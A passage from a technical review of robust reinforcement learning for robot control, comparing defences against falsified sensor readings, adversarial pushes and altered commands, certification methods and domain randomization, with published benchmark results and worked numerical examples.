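ATLA works best when the policy is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one step to the next. Memory helps because, while the adversary is fixed, each true state produces false readings according to a fixed rule, so the policy's task is a partially observable MDP. The current reading alone doesn't identify the state, and the best action generally depends on earlier readings and actions. For example, if a knee was just at 0.5 radian and the last command barely moved it, a reading of 0.6 is suspect. A policy that receives only the current reading can't make that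 comparison.

The 2021 paper trained 21 policies for each setting, subjected each policy to six kinds of attack, and reported results for the policy with median robustness. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under any attack.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 7117 / −660 | 5687 / −872 |
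| PPO with memory | 3060 / 784 | 2785 / 1259 | 5609 / −886 | 5696 / −513 |
| Critic-guided attacks | 2755 / 291 | 4058 / 733 | 5241 / 447 | 3469 / −672 |
| SA-PPO | 3705 / 1076 | 4487 / 2908 | 3632 / 3028 | 4292 / 2511 |
| ATLA without memory | 2559 / 976 | 3138 / 2213 | 5417 / 2170 | 4894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5766 / 2485 | 5612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and SA penalty | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 6157 / 4806 | 5359 / 3765 |

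Memory without an adversary helps little, since ordinary training doesn't teach the policy to discount false readings. ATLA without the penalty is weak on Ant, whose 111 readings give an adversary many ways to exploit an irregular network. SA-PPO smooths the network but doesn't teach the policy to avoid precarious situations. The combination has the highest return under attack on all four robots, which supports the 2021 paper's claim that an irregular network and risky behavior are separate weaknesses. The paper's attacks did not include PA-AD, which appeared later that year, so the reported returns under attack are probably too high.

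The adversary's practice runs also add a lot to ATLA's training. In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) reproduced ATLA for the three smaller robots and trained it for 2,441 iterations, compared with 976 for plain PPO.

### Penalizing harmful changes only

SA-PPO treats every change of action as equally bad. A false reading that makes a gripper close slightly earlier costs as much as one that makes it open in mid-air, provided the commands shift by the same amount. Oikarinen and colleagues designed RADIAL (Robust Adversarial Loss) to take the consequences into account. Its training loss is a weighted sum

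$$\mathcal{L} = \kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nom}} + (1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},$$

in which $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nom}}$ is the ordinary loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is an upper limit on what that loss could become under false readings.

For PPO, the upper limit uses the advantage, which is PPO's estimate of how much better an action turned out than usual. Interval bounds give the lowest and highest probability that the policy could assign to the recorded action under any allowed false reading. RADIAL puts the lowest probability into PPO's formula if the advantage is positive and the highest if it is negative. For example, if the Gaussian policy from before has $\sigma = 0.2$, the recorded action is 0.1 above the mean, and a false reading can move the mean by 0.1 either way, RADIAL treats the action as 31% less probable than it was if the advantage is positive, and 13% more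 probable if it is negative. Training then has to make good actions likely and bad ones unlikely over the whole range of allowed readings.

For tasks with a small set of actions, RADIAL instead penalizes overlap between the value ranges of different actions. It weights the penalty by how much the actions differ in value, so the policy can switch between two equally good actions without penalty.

The original robot tests of RADIAL used only the MAD attack. On HalfCheetah, RADIAL scored 4724 without an attack and 4009 with one, compared with 5566 and 1484 for plain PPO. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* tested a RADIAL policy on the same robot in 2025, and its score fell from 4739 without an attack to 1327 under Robust Sarsa. RADIAL relies on an advantage calculated from unattacked experience, which can't be used to tell whether an action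 leads to a state that the next false reading would make dangerous.

Liang and colleagues illustrate this gap with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Both earn the same return without an attack. Smoothing the policy reduces the size of each mistake, but on the dangerous route even a tiny mistake is fatal, and only the other route is safe. Their method, WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), estimates the return under continued attack and teaches the policy to prefer actions for which that return is high. The estimate satisfies

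$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big],$$

where $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ contains the actions that a false reading could trigger in the next state $s'$. The minimum runs over actions and not over readings, so nobody has to train an adversary. In one round of training with PPO:

1. The policy runs without an attack and records its experience.
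2. Interval bounds give the range of commands that false readings could cause in each recorded next state.
3. Fifty gradient steps look for the command in that range with the lowest value $\underline{Q}$.
4. A second critic learns to predict the recorded reward plus the discounted value of that command.
5. PPO updates the policy using the ordinary advantage plus a weighted $\underline{Q}$, together with the SA-PPO penalty.

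The penalty in step 5 has more weight in states where a bad action would do a lot of harm. For an arm, that might be the moment before contact. WocaR needs about half as many training steps as ATLA or RADIAL on the three smaller robots, and three quarters as many on Ant. Its Walker2d policy learned to lower the robot's body, whereas a policy trained against PA-AD learned to hop on one leg. Liang and colleagues suspect that the hopping policy adapted too closely to one attacker.

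In theory the estimate is a lower limit on the return under attack, because interval bounds include every command that could occur and usually some that couldn't. But the critic is a trained network and can be wrong about states that unattacked runs never visit. Also, one of the paper's appendices describes computing the bounds with interval methods, while another describes a gradient search, which could miss possible commands and so invalidate the limit.

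### What the defences keep under newer tests

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* reports returns for SA-PPO and WocaR under six attacks, including PA-AD. The cells again show the return without an attack and the lowest return under attack.

| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3518 / 1286 | 4875 / 997 | 4780 / 1443 |
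| WocaR | 3629 / 1171 | 4226 / 1064 | 4723 / 2270 |

WocaR is clearly better on HalfCheetah but not on the other two robots, where the differences are small compared with the variation between episodes. Both methods lose at least three quarters of their return on Walker2d. The earlier 2025 paper reports nearly identical figures, so both papers probably use the same measurements and do not confirm each other.

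Results for the same method also vary a good deal from one trained policy to another, so a single defended policy is poor evidence about the method. The SA-PPO policy for Ant in this set keeps a reward of 2355 under PA-AD, but the one that Sun and colleagues attacked in 2021 walked backwards.

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) extends alternating training to algorithms that reuse stored experience, which should reduce the amount of new data it needs. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* still uses the older SA-PPO, ATLA and WocaR as its defended policies, and in the October 2026 benchmark of Chen and colleagues, ATLA with memory and the SA penalty performs best under observation errors. That benchmark includes neither RADIAL nor WocaR, so it doesn't show which of these defences is strongest.

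### The cost when nobody attacks

A policy that reacts little to errors in its observations also reacts less to real differences. Suppose training ensures that an error of up to 0.15 in a reading changes the command by at most $c$. If two true readings are 0.3 apart, their midpoint is within 0.15 of each, so their commands can differ by at most $2c$, even if the robot should respond to them quite differently.

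The drop in score without an attack is largest on HalfCheetah, where SA-PPO scored 3632 in the 2021 tests, about half of plain PPO's 7117. On Ant it scored 25% lower than plain PPO. A higher penalty weight makes the drop larger, and a Hopper policy trained with $\kappa = 1$ scored only 1436. But the drop depends on the method as well as on the budget. ATLA with memory and the penalty scored 13% lower than plain PPO on HalfCheetah and 6% lower on Ant. Its HalfCheetah policy scored 4806 under the worst attack, which is higher than SA-PPO's score without an attack.

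The penalty does not always lower the return when there is no attack. On Humanoid it raised the unattacked return from 5271 to 6624, perhaps because it made learning more stable on a robot that is usually hard to train. Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 policies in each setting to check that such gains were not due to one lucky run.

Oikarinen and colleagues found a related effect with image inputs in CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. On the training levels, RADIAL scored 7.12 and plain PPO 8.31. On new levels, RADIAL scored 6.66 and plain PPO 6.65. When an attacker could change each pixel by up to 5 steps on the 0–255 scale, RADIAL still scored 6.67 on the new levels, but plain PPO fell to 3.36. Part of the skill that RADIAL gave up was therefore specific to the training levels. In Jumper, another of the games, RADIAL scored somewhat lower than plain PPO on new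 levels too.

### What a certificate can guarantee

Attacks give only an upper limit on a policy's worst-case return. A certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no error within the budget can do more than a stated amount of harm. The two main ways to certify robot policies are interval bounds and deliberately added noise.

Interval bounds are most useful when the policy chooses from a short list of actions. If the lowest possible value of the chosen action exceeds the highest possible value of every other action, no false reading within the budget can change the choice. With a budget that let each pixel change by at most 1 on the 0–255 scale, Zhang and colleagues certified every action of their policy for the video game Pong in the recorded games. An attacker within that budget could not have changed those games, so their scores were guaranteed too. In RoadRunner, they could certify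 only 47.5% of the actions.

Once a single action can change, the game may continue in unchecked states. An exhaustive check would have to follow every possible sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the game. Oikarinen and colleagues proposed the Greedy Worst-Case Reward, which plays the game once and at each step takes the action that the policy rates lowest among those a false reading could trigger. Their comparison policy for RoadRunner, trained with the SA penalty, scored 44,300 under a ten-step gradient attack but zero on this measure, while RADIAL scored 45,770. A real attack might do less damage than the zero suggests, because the intervals may include actions that no false reading could trigger. A high score doesn't guarantee robustness either, since the worst action at one step may not be part of the worst sequence.

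Continuous motor commands are harder still, because a false reading nearly always changes the command a little, so the robot leaves its recorded path at the first step. Interval bounds can give a maximum for how far a false reading shifts each command, and the SA penalty made this maximum a few times smaller on five simulated robots. However, these bounds don't limit the loss of return. Zhang and colleagues consider a certified return impossible for most reinforcement learning tasks because the dynamics and rewards are so complex.

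Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network. The operator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the readings on purpose and measures how often the policy succeeds. If it succeeds with probability $p$, then an additional error whose Euclidean length is $r$ leaves a success probability of at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The noise already makes the policy face a wide spread of readings, and a small extra error cannot change that spread very much. Wu and colleagues, with a method called CROP, and Kumar and colleagues, with policy smoothing, extended this principle from image classifiers to trained policies. The resulting certificates can cover single actions or the reward of an entire episode.

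The error budget for an entire episode is small once it is spread over every reading. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and a policy that succeeds in 90% of noisy runs, the guaranteed success rate is 61% for a total error of length 0.2 and 24% for one of length 0.4. This length is calculated over all readings at all steps. For Hopper, with 11 readings and 1,000 steps, a total of 0.2 spread evenly is 0.0019 per reading. The attacks in the tables above allow 0.075, about 40 times as much, and the certificate guarantees practically nothing against them. More noise would extend the guarantee, but only if the policy could still do its job with such poor readings.

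A policy trained without noise loses much of its performance when it is smoothed, and Liang and colleagues object that the early work concentrated on theory and neglected training. More recent methods combine smoothing with training. Chen and colleagues list a 2024 method, by a different group also cited as Sun, that includes smoothing in the learning algorithm, and *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* adds a term to PPO that rewards a larger certified radius. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) replaces the average return with measures that give more weight to bad outcomes, which suits a robot whose rare failures do the most damage.

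Each certificate holds only for the kind of error in its assumptions. A certificate that assumes a limit on the error in each sensor reading does not cover a slippery floor, a late command or a patch that completely hides part of the camera image. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that "certified" and "robust" can sound more convincing to non-experts than they should. They avoid the common name "certified defence" for training methods like theirs because such training provides no certificate for unseen data.

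## Adversaries that push the robot or alter its commands

A false sensor reading harms a robot only through its policy, but a shove or an altered motor command moves the robot directly. Making the policy less sensitive to its readings does not help here, because when something pushes a walking robot, the readings are correct and the robot should react to them. Most training methods for this case add a second policy to the simulator, an adversary that learns where and when to push. This game is easy to set up but hard to train well, and much of the research since 2017 aims to improve this training.

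### Forces that stand in for a wrong model

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, brought Morimoto and Doya's disturber to deep neural networks. Their method, RARL, treats a modelling error as an extra force. For mass, this follows from Newton's second law. If a robot's torso has mass $m$ in the simulator but $m+\Delta m$ in reality, a force $F$ gives it an acceleration $a$ with $(m+\Delta m)\,a = F$, so

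$$m\,a = F - \Delta m\,a .$$

The simulated torso therefore moves like the real one if a force of $\Delta m\,a$ opposes its acceleration and, to account for gravity, a force of $\Delta m\,g$ pulls it down. Similarly, extra friction under a foot is equivalent to a force at the contact point opposing the motion.

At each step, the robot's policy $\pi$ and the adversary $\nu$ both receive the true state. The policy chooses an action $a_t$, the adversary chooses a force $w_t$, and the simulator computes the next state from both. The robot collects the reward and the adversary collects its negative, which makes this a zero-sum game:

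$$\max_\pi \min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, w_t)\Big].$$

Solving the game exactly at every update would take too much computation, so RARL trains the two sides in turn, as ATLA later did with false readings. RARL updates the robot's policy against a fixed adversary for a set number of iterations, then updates the adversary against the fixed policy, and repeats until neither improves much. The designer decides where the forces act and how large they may be. A higher force limit concentrates training on worse episodes, but beyond some point the robot can't succeed at all and training becomes unstable.

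Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO. The table gives the return of the best policy from each group when nothing pushes the robot.

| Robot | Where the adversary pushes | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Centre of the pole | 1000 | 1000 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5093 | 5444 |
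| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 | 354 |
| Hopper | Foot | 3614 | 3590 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 5418 | 5854 |

RARL outperforms the TRPO baseline even without the adversary, as the paper's abstract claims, when scores are averaged over all 50 policies on the four harder tasks. However, the best RARL policies for Swimmer and Hopper score slightly lower than the best TRPO policies. Much of the benefit comes from fewer failed training runs.

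Pinto and colleagues then tested the policies with different torso masses and friction coefficients, without further training. In their plots, the TRPO policies lost a large part of their return when the friction changed, and the RARL policies scored higher for most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The Hopper result is more informative because the adversary pushed only the foot while the test changed the mass of the torso, so the policy had evidently learned more than how to cancel the forces it met in training.

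The adversary's behaviour may explain this. While Hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed upward, which reduced the foot's grip, so the robot in effect trained on a slippery floor. On InvertedPendulum, a pole on a moving cart, the adversary pushed the pole further over when the cart was still and the pole was already tilted. When the cart was moving fast with the pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to stay under the pole and could run off the end of its track.

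### Replaced and mixed commands

Choosing contact points and force limits requires knowledge of the robot. Tessler and colleagues avoid this by letting the adversary act through the robot's own motors, with a single number $\alpha$ for its strength. They propose two models. In the replacement model, which they call the probabilistic action robust MDP, the robot executes its policy's action $a$ with probability $1-\alpha$ and the adversary's action $\bar a$ with probability $\alpha$. In the mixing model, the noisy action robust MDP, it always executes the blend

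$$(1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar a .$$

Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$, commands range from −1 to 1, the policy commands 0.8 and the adversary commands −1. Under mixing, the motor executes $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.62$ at every step. Under replacement, it executes −1 in one step out of ten on average, and 0.8 in the rest. The mean command is 0.62 either way, but Tessler and colleagues associate replacement with sudden pushes, because it is occasional and large, and mixing with an error in the robot's mass, because it acts at every step. Under mixing, the policy can compensate by raising its command, but while the adversary stays at −1, even the maximum command of 1 makes the motor execute only 0.8.

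The replacement model is mathematically easier. If $Q$ is the value of an executed action, the expected value of a step is $(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,Q(s,\bar a)$. Each side controls one term of this sum, so neither needs to predict the other's action. There is an optimal policy that does not randomize, and Tessler and colleagues prove that a simple alternating scheme converges to the solution if every calculation is exact.

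Under mixing, the value of a step is $Q\big(s,(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a\big)$, which does not separate into one term for the policy's action and one for the adversary's. For example, suppose that $\alpha = 0.1$ and that the reward in a one-step task is the square of the executed command. If the policy always commands 1, the adversary can command −1 and reduce the reward to $0.8^2 = 0.64$. If the policy chooses between 1 and −1 by coin flip, the adversary has no useful direction to push in, and the expected reward is at least $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The best policy under mixing may therefore have to randomize, so the simple scheme loses its guarantee.

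Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains a policy without built-in randomness by following the gradient of a critic. They chose settings on Hopper, including $\alpha = 0.1$, and kept them for the other MuJoCo robots. Both models outperformed plain DDPG on most robots, both over a range of masses not seen in training and when nothing disturbed the robot. The exception was InvertedPendulum, where the replacement model did worse than plain DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on Hopper may not suit a pendulum, or that the adversary was too strong for any policy to keep the pole upright.

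A further test points towards the second explanation. In theory, it doesn't matter in the replacement model whether the policy or the adversary gets more updates, but in practice giving the adversary more updates lowered performance. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which proposes a competing method, also tested the replacement model and found that it lacked robustness.

### When the adversary gets ahead

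In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Hu and Başar studied RARL on linear-quadratic problems, where the next state is a linear function of the state, the command and the disturbance, and the cost is quadratic. Control engineers have solved such problems exactly for decades, but RARL may be unstable or fail to converge on them, according to the summary by Wu, Zhang and colleagues in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026).

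An invented system with a single number as its state shows one way this can happen:

$$s_{t+1} = 1.2\,s_t + u_t + w_t .$$

A controller that applies $u = -0.5s$ shrinks the state to 70% of its size at every step. If the adversary learns to apply $w = 0.4s$, the state grows by 10% per step, and after 50 steps it is 117 times as large. A controller with $u = -1.2s$ would easily withstand the same adversary, so the game has a good solution, but training has to find it from episodes in which the state keeps growing. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out that for systems that are hard to stabilize, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller.

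*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* restricts both the robot's and the adversary's policies so that the system remains stable during training. The method was tested on simulated robots and a real quadcopter. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Huang et al.) drops the zero-sum assumption, so the robot's loss is no longer exactly the adversary's gain. This produces situations that are hard but solvable, and training was more stable in robot control and highway merging. For four-legged robots, *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* replaces pushes drawn from a fixed distribution with a learned disturbance, because the most useful push is one the robot can barely recover from.

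Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, make large forces unattractive by dividing the robot's accumulated cost $c$ by the accumulated squared force:

$$J = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t \|w_t\|^2\big]} .$$

The robot's policy minimizes the ratio of cost to squared disturbance, and the adversary maximizes it. If the adversary doubles all its forces, the denominator quadruples, so the ratio rises only if the cost more than quadruples. An increase in cost from 10 to 15 would lower the ratio, while a jump from 10 to 60 because the robot fell over would raise it. Morimoto and Doya had to set a penalty per unit of disturbance by hand, and Lee and Lee want to do without one.

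They don't quite succeed. Even an undisturbed robot has some cost, so the ratio grows without limit as the forces shrink to zero, and the ideal adversary would hardly push at all. In the training program, Lee and Lee add 1 to the estimates they divide by. This removes the incentive to shrink the forces to zero, but for small forces it acts much like a penalty on force with a fixed weight.

Lee and Lee compared their method, CoDRA, with DDPG, RARL, both of Tessler and colleagues' models, domain randomization and random pushes, training 20 policies with each. CoDRA's clearest gain was on a double pendulum, two linked poles on a cart, where an episode ends if the poles fall. Under a constant sideways force of 4 units, the poles fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA and in 54% to 100% with the other methods. At 6 units, above the adversary's limit of 5 during training, they fell in 78% of episodes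 with CoDRA and in at least 87% with every other method.

With altered masses and no force, CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations, but its average lead over training with random pushes across all nine was too small to be statistically reliable. With a heavy upper pole on a light lower one, its cost was 6.17, against 1.65 for the replacement model. On the single pendulum, RARL and plain DDPG beat CoDRA both without a force and under the largest force. Plain DDPG's cost on the unaltered double pendulum was about 30 times CoDRA's, so part of CoDRA's lead there may come from learning to balance at all within 100,000 steps rather than from robustness. The test forces were constant, so CoDRA's policies have not been tested against an adversary trained against them.

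Wu and colleagues give the adversary a reason to hold back when the robot is already in trouble. Their method, RACER, adds a risk term $R(s)$ to the game, and the adversary's reward becomes

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\big(r + R(s)\big), \qquad R(s) = \sum_i \beta_i \max(0,\; \epsilon_i - s_i),$$

where each $s_i$ is a quantity that should not drop too low, such as the height of the torso, $\epsilon_i$ is its danger threshold and $\beta_i$ a weight. With a threshold of 1 metre, a weight of 2 and a torso at 0.7 metres, the adversary loses 0.6 at every step. On Walker-Run, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run, Wu and colleagues also tried the reverse, an adversary that pushes harder in risky states. Training became much less stable and ended at lower returns.

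RACER's other component penalizes disagreement between the two critics in SAC, which uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating an action's value. Adversarial pushes make the critics disagree more. If they value a good action at 100 and 60, training uses the 60, and the policy may learn to avoid that action. The penalty is the squared difference between the critics' estimates, divided by the typical size of those estimates. Doubling all rewards doubles the penalty but quadruples the critics' main loss, so the penalty's relative weight is halved, although Wu and colleagues describe the penalty as approximately independent of the reward scale.

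The evidence for RACER is thinner than for CoDRA. Wu and colleagues trained five policies per method on four tasks, then trained a fresh adversary against each finished policy, which is a demanding test. RACER had the highest average on all four tasks, for example 300 on Walker-Run against 258 for RARL. But on every task, its lead over the best competing adversarial method is smaller than one standard deviation of its own scores. They did not attack the plain SAC policies, so the comparison can't show how much any adversarial method gained over ordinary training. The critic penalty had erratic effects. On Walker-Run, a weight of 0.0001 raised the average return from 214 to 264, but a weight ten times larger lowered it to 205.

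### Too used to one opponent

Even stable training can teach the robot to compensate for an adversary that may later be absent. Under the mixing model, a policy trained against an adversary that always outputs −1 learns to command 1 whenever it needs 0.8. Once the adversary is gone, the motor executes the full 1 and overshoots. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or south. If the wind in each place always comes from the same side, the robot learns to lean against it and may lose its balance in still air.

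Randomizing the adversary's pushes does not solve the problem. If the adversary adds a little Gaussian noise to its chosen force, the robot can still cancel most of that force. If it adds a lot, the pushes average out and the robot learns to ignore them. Neither amount of noise teaches the robot that a strong push, such as wind, may come from the north for one entire episode and from the south for the next.

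Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train a population of adversaries and pick one at random for each whole episode. PPO updates the robot's policy on all episodes, and each adversary only on the episodes in which it took part. If the robot starts to lean against one adversary, another can exploit this by pushing the opposite way. The objective doesn't force the adversaries to differ. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on the adversaries' random starting networks and the randomness of training for this, and report that it is enough. A drawback of a larger population is that each adversary gets a smaller share of the experience.

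A high score during training may only mean that the adversaries were weak, so such a policy also needs careful testing. Vinitsky and colleagues selected their settings on robots with altered mass and friction, trained ten policies per method, and tested them on eight further alterations of Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah. They report that training against a single adversary did not consistently improve robustness, and that new adversaries could easily exploit the resulting policies. Training against a population of adversaries improved robustness on all three robots. It did about as well as domain randomization, even though the randomized policies had trained directly on the ranges of mass and friction used for selection, while the population only altered the robot's commands. This is good evidence against relying on one adversary. The hopping Walker2d policy that Liang and colleagues suspected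 of adapting too closely to PA-AD may show that the same problem occurs when the adversary falsifies the robot's readings.

### A worst-case critic in place of an opponent

An adversary can also leave the robot too cautious to do its job. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, found large losses when they reran the two models of Tessler and colleagues, and developed a method that needs no adversary during training. The robot gathers its experience undisturbed, and a special critic estimates how badly things could go if something altered every later command by up to $\epsilon$. For a policy $\mu$ without built-in randomness, this critic satisfies

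$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} Q_{\text{adv}}\big(s',\,\mu(s')+\delta\big)\Big].$$

WocaR applies the same principle to false readings. The method here minimizes directly over the change $\delta$ in the command, using a few gradient steps to approximate the solution. It also trains an ordinary critic $Q$, and the policy follows a weighted average of the two critics' gradients, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6. If the gradients conflict, the method first removes from each the component that opposes the other. The procedure is guaranteed to converge to the best policy when the calculations are exact, but the guarantee doesn't hold with neural networks.

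The main comparison uses TD3, an improved version of DDPG. Each cell gives the return without an attack and then under the strongest attack tested. This attack always makes the change to the command that a worst-case critic scores lowest. Nie and colleagues trained a separate critic to attack each policy. For the replacement and mixing models, they report whichever of the two did better in each test.

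| Training method | Ant | Walker2d | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 5548 / 719 | 3953 / 740 | 3155 / 621 | 9745 / 2941 |
| TD3 with random command noise | 5330 / 2130 | 3830 / 1064 | 2887 / 778 | 11167 / 2902 |
| Replacement or mixing | 705 / 56 | 2616 / 1070 | 2865 / 806 | 1461 / 676 |
| Worst-case critic | 6228 / 2853 | 4725 / 1172 | 3618 / 914 | 12088 / 3228 |

On Ant and HalfCheetah, training with the adversary reduced the unattacked return by at least 85%, and the policies also did worse under attack. Tessler and colleagues had reported gains on most robots, so the choice of settings may explain part of this drop. But performance also fell in another laboratory's tests. On Lee and Lee's single pendulum, the cost without any disturbance was 4.24 for the replacement model and 8.17 for mixing, compared with 0.61 for plain DDPG.

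The worst-case critic has the best score in every column, with or without an attack, which makes it the most convincing answer so far to the problem of caution. Under attack, however, it beats training with random command noise by a sizeable margin only on Ant. On Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah, the difference is smaller than the standard error of either score. With PPO instead of TD3, the method did better on Hopper, scoring 2575 under attack compared with 1773 for training with noise.

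Even the policies trained with the worst-case critic lose 54% of their return on Ant and about three quarters on the other three robots. The attack follows the same equation as the defence, so an adversary trained by reinforcement learning against these policies might well lower the scores further. Several defences against false readings looked much weaker when researchers tried a different kind of attack.

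## Training across randomized simulators

Domain randomization prepares a policy for model mismatch by training it in many randomly varied simulators. If the real machine resembles some of them, the policy should work on it too. The method is simpler than training against an adversary, and in tests by Vinitsky and colleagues it did about as well as training against a population of adversaries. But somebody has to decide what to vary and by how much, which can take days of trial and error on a real robot.

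### What varies, and when

Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, distinguish visual randomization, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, from dynamics randomization, which varies properties such as mass, joint friction and contact forces. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, point out that a policy should ignore differences in how the world appears to its sensors but adapt to differences in how it moves. For example, a robot pushing an object across a table should adjust its push to the table's friction but not to whether the table is grey or brown.

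For an arm that pushes a puck across a table, Valassakis and colleagues varied 67 quantities. These include the masses of the arm's links, the damping and friction of its joints, the gains and frequency of its controller, the puck's size, mass and friction, and the delay and noise in the measured positions. Training with such a list $\xi$ of simulator settings works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, the program draws $\xi$ from a distribution $p$.
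2. The policy controls the simulated robot until the episode ends. Masses and friction keep their values throughout, while sensor noise changes at every step.
3. After a batch of episodes, an ordinary algorithm such as PPO or SAC updates the policy.

This procedure maximizes the average-case objective, with $p$ as the distribution of conditions. The shape of $p$ matters as well as its limits. If a joint's damping may lie anywhere from a quarter of its estimated value to four times that estimate, a uniform draw would exceed the estimate 80% of the time. Valassakis and colleagues therefore draw such factors on a logarithmic scale, which makes values above and below the estimate equally likely.

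### The pushing arm and the use of memory

The standard example is *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, by Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018). They trained a policy entirely in simulation to push a puck to a target on a table, varying the masses and damping of the arm's links, among other conditions, between episodes. On the real arm, with no further training, the policy reliably moved the puck to its target from random starting positions. It performed about as well as in simulation and tolerated considerable calibration errors. The benchmark paper by Chen and colleagues also lists the experiment among those that address delays and irregular timing.

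Randomization makes training slower. Peng, Pinto and colleagues, in *Generalizing from simulation*, estimate that varying the dynamics triples the training time, and that learning from images takes five to ten times as long as learning from the state.

The 2018 policy was an LSTM, a network with memory, which was also the type that worked best in ATLA. The memory is meant to let the policy infer the current dynamics from their effects. In an invented example, a puck has to move 10 centimetres. A push of strength $u$ moves it $u$ centimetres on a smooth table but only $u/2$ on a rough one. A policy without memory can't tell the tables apart, so it needs one rule for both. If it pushes with 1.2 times the remaining distance, which minimizes the average squared error after one push, the puck ends up 2 centimetres too far on the smooth table and 4 centimetres short on the rough one. A second push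 on the rough table still leaves it 1.6 centimetres short. A policy with memory can use the fact that a push of 12 moved the puck only 6 centimetres, and choose a second push of 8, which puts it exactly on target.

In this example, the lack of memory costs only time. For some systems it makes control impossible. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) considers collections of linear systems that no static linear controller can stabilize together, although a controller that also uses past readings can. A simple case is

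$$s_{t+1} = a\,s_t + u_t, \qquad a = 1.2 \text{ or } a = -1.2 .$$

A static controller $u_t = -k s_t$ multiplies the state by $a-k$ at every step, and the state shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The factors for the two systems differ by 2.4, so no $k$ works for both. The rule $u_t = -0.5\,s_{t-1}$, which uses the previous reading, stabilizes both, and the oscillations shrink by about 29% per step. Memory can therefore help even when the controller does not explicitly identify which system it is controlling.

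### Random forces instead of random parameters

Valassakis and colleagues compared several methods on a real seven-joint Sawyer arm. One of them, random force injection, leaves masses and friction at their best estimates and adds a random force to the simulator's equations of motion:

$$M(q)\,\dot v + c(q,v) = \tau + f_{\text{ext}} + f_r .$$

Here $q$ and $v$ are the positions and velocities of the arm and any movable objects, $M$ is the mass matrix, $c$ collects forces such as gravity, $\tau$ contains the motor torques, and $f_{\text{ext}}$ contains external forces such as those from contact. At each time step, the simulator draws a new value for every component of $f_r$ from a uniform distribution centred on zero. Setting the 7 to 13 force ranges took a few hours, compared with several days for the ranges of the 31 to 67 simulator parameters.

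The arm had to reach a point, push a puck to a target, and tilt a plate so that an object slid to a target. Each policy made 21 real attempts at reaching, 21 at pushing and 7 at sliding. The table shows success rates in percent, in simulation and then on the real arm. Each policy's simulated tests used the same variation as its training, so the simulated scores come from tests of unequal difficulty.

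| Variation in training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy without memory** | | | |
| None | 100 / 19 | 100 / 19 | 100 / 0 |
| Random parameters | 99 / 62 | 55 / 33 | 40 / 0 |
| Random forces | 100 / 86 | 100 / 81 | 78 / 14 |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delay | 99 / 71 | 64 / 38 | 56 / 0 |
| **Policy with memory** | | | |
| None | 100 / 0 | 67 / 10 | 94 / 0 |
| Random parameters | 99 / 14 | 33 / 33 | 68 / 0 |
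| Random forces | 100 / 10 | 33 / 38 | 80 / 0 |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delay | 99 / 29 | 33 / 14 | 44 / 0 |

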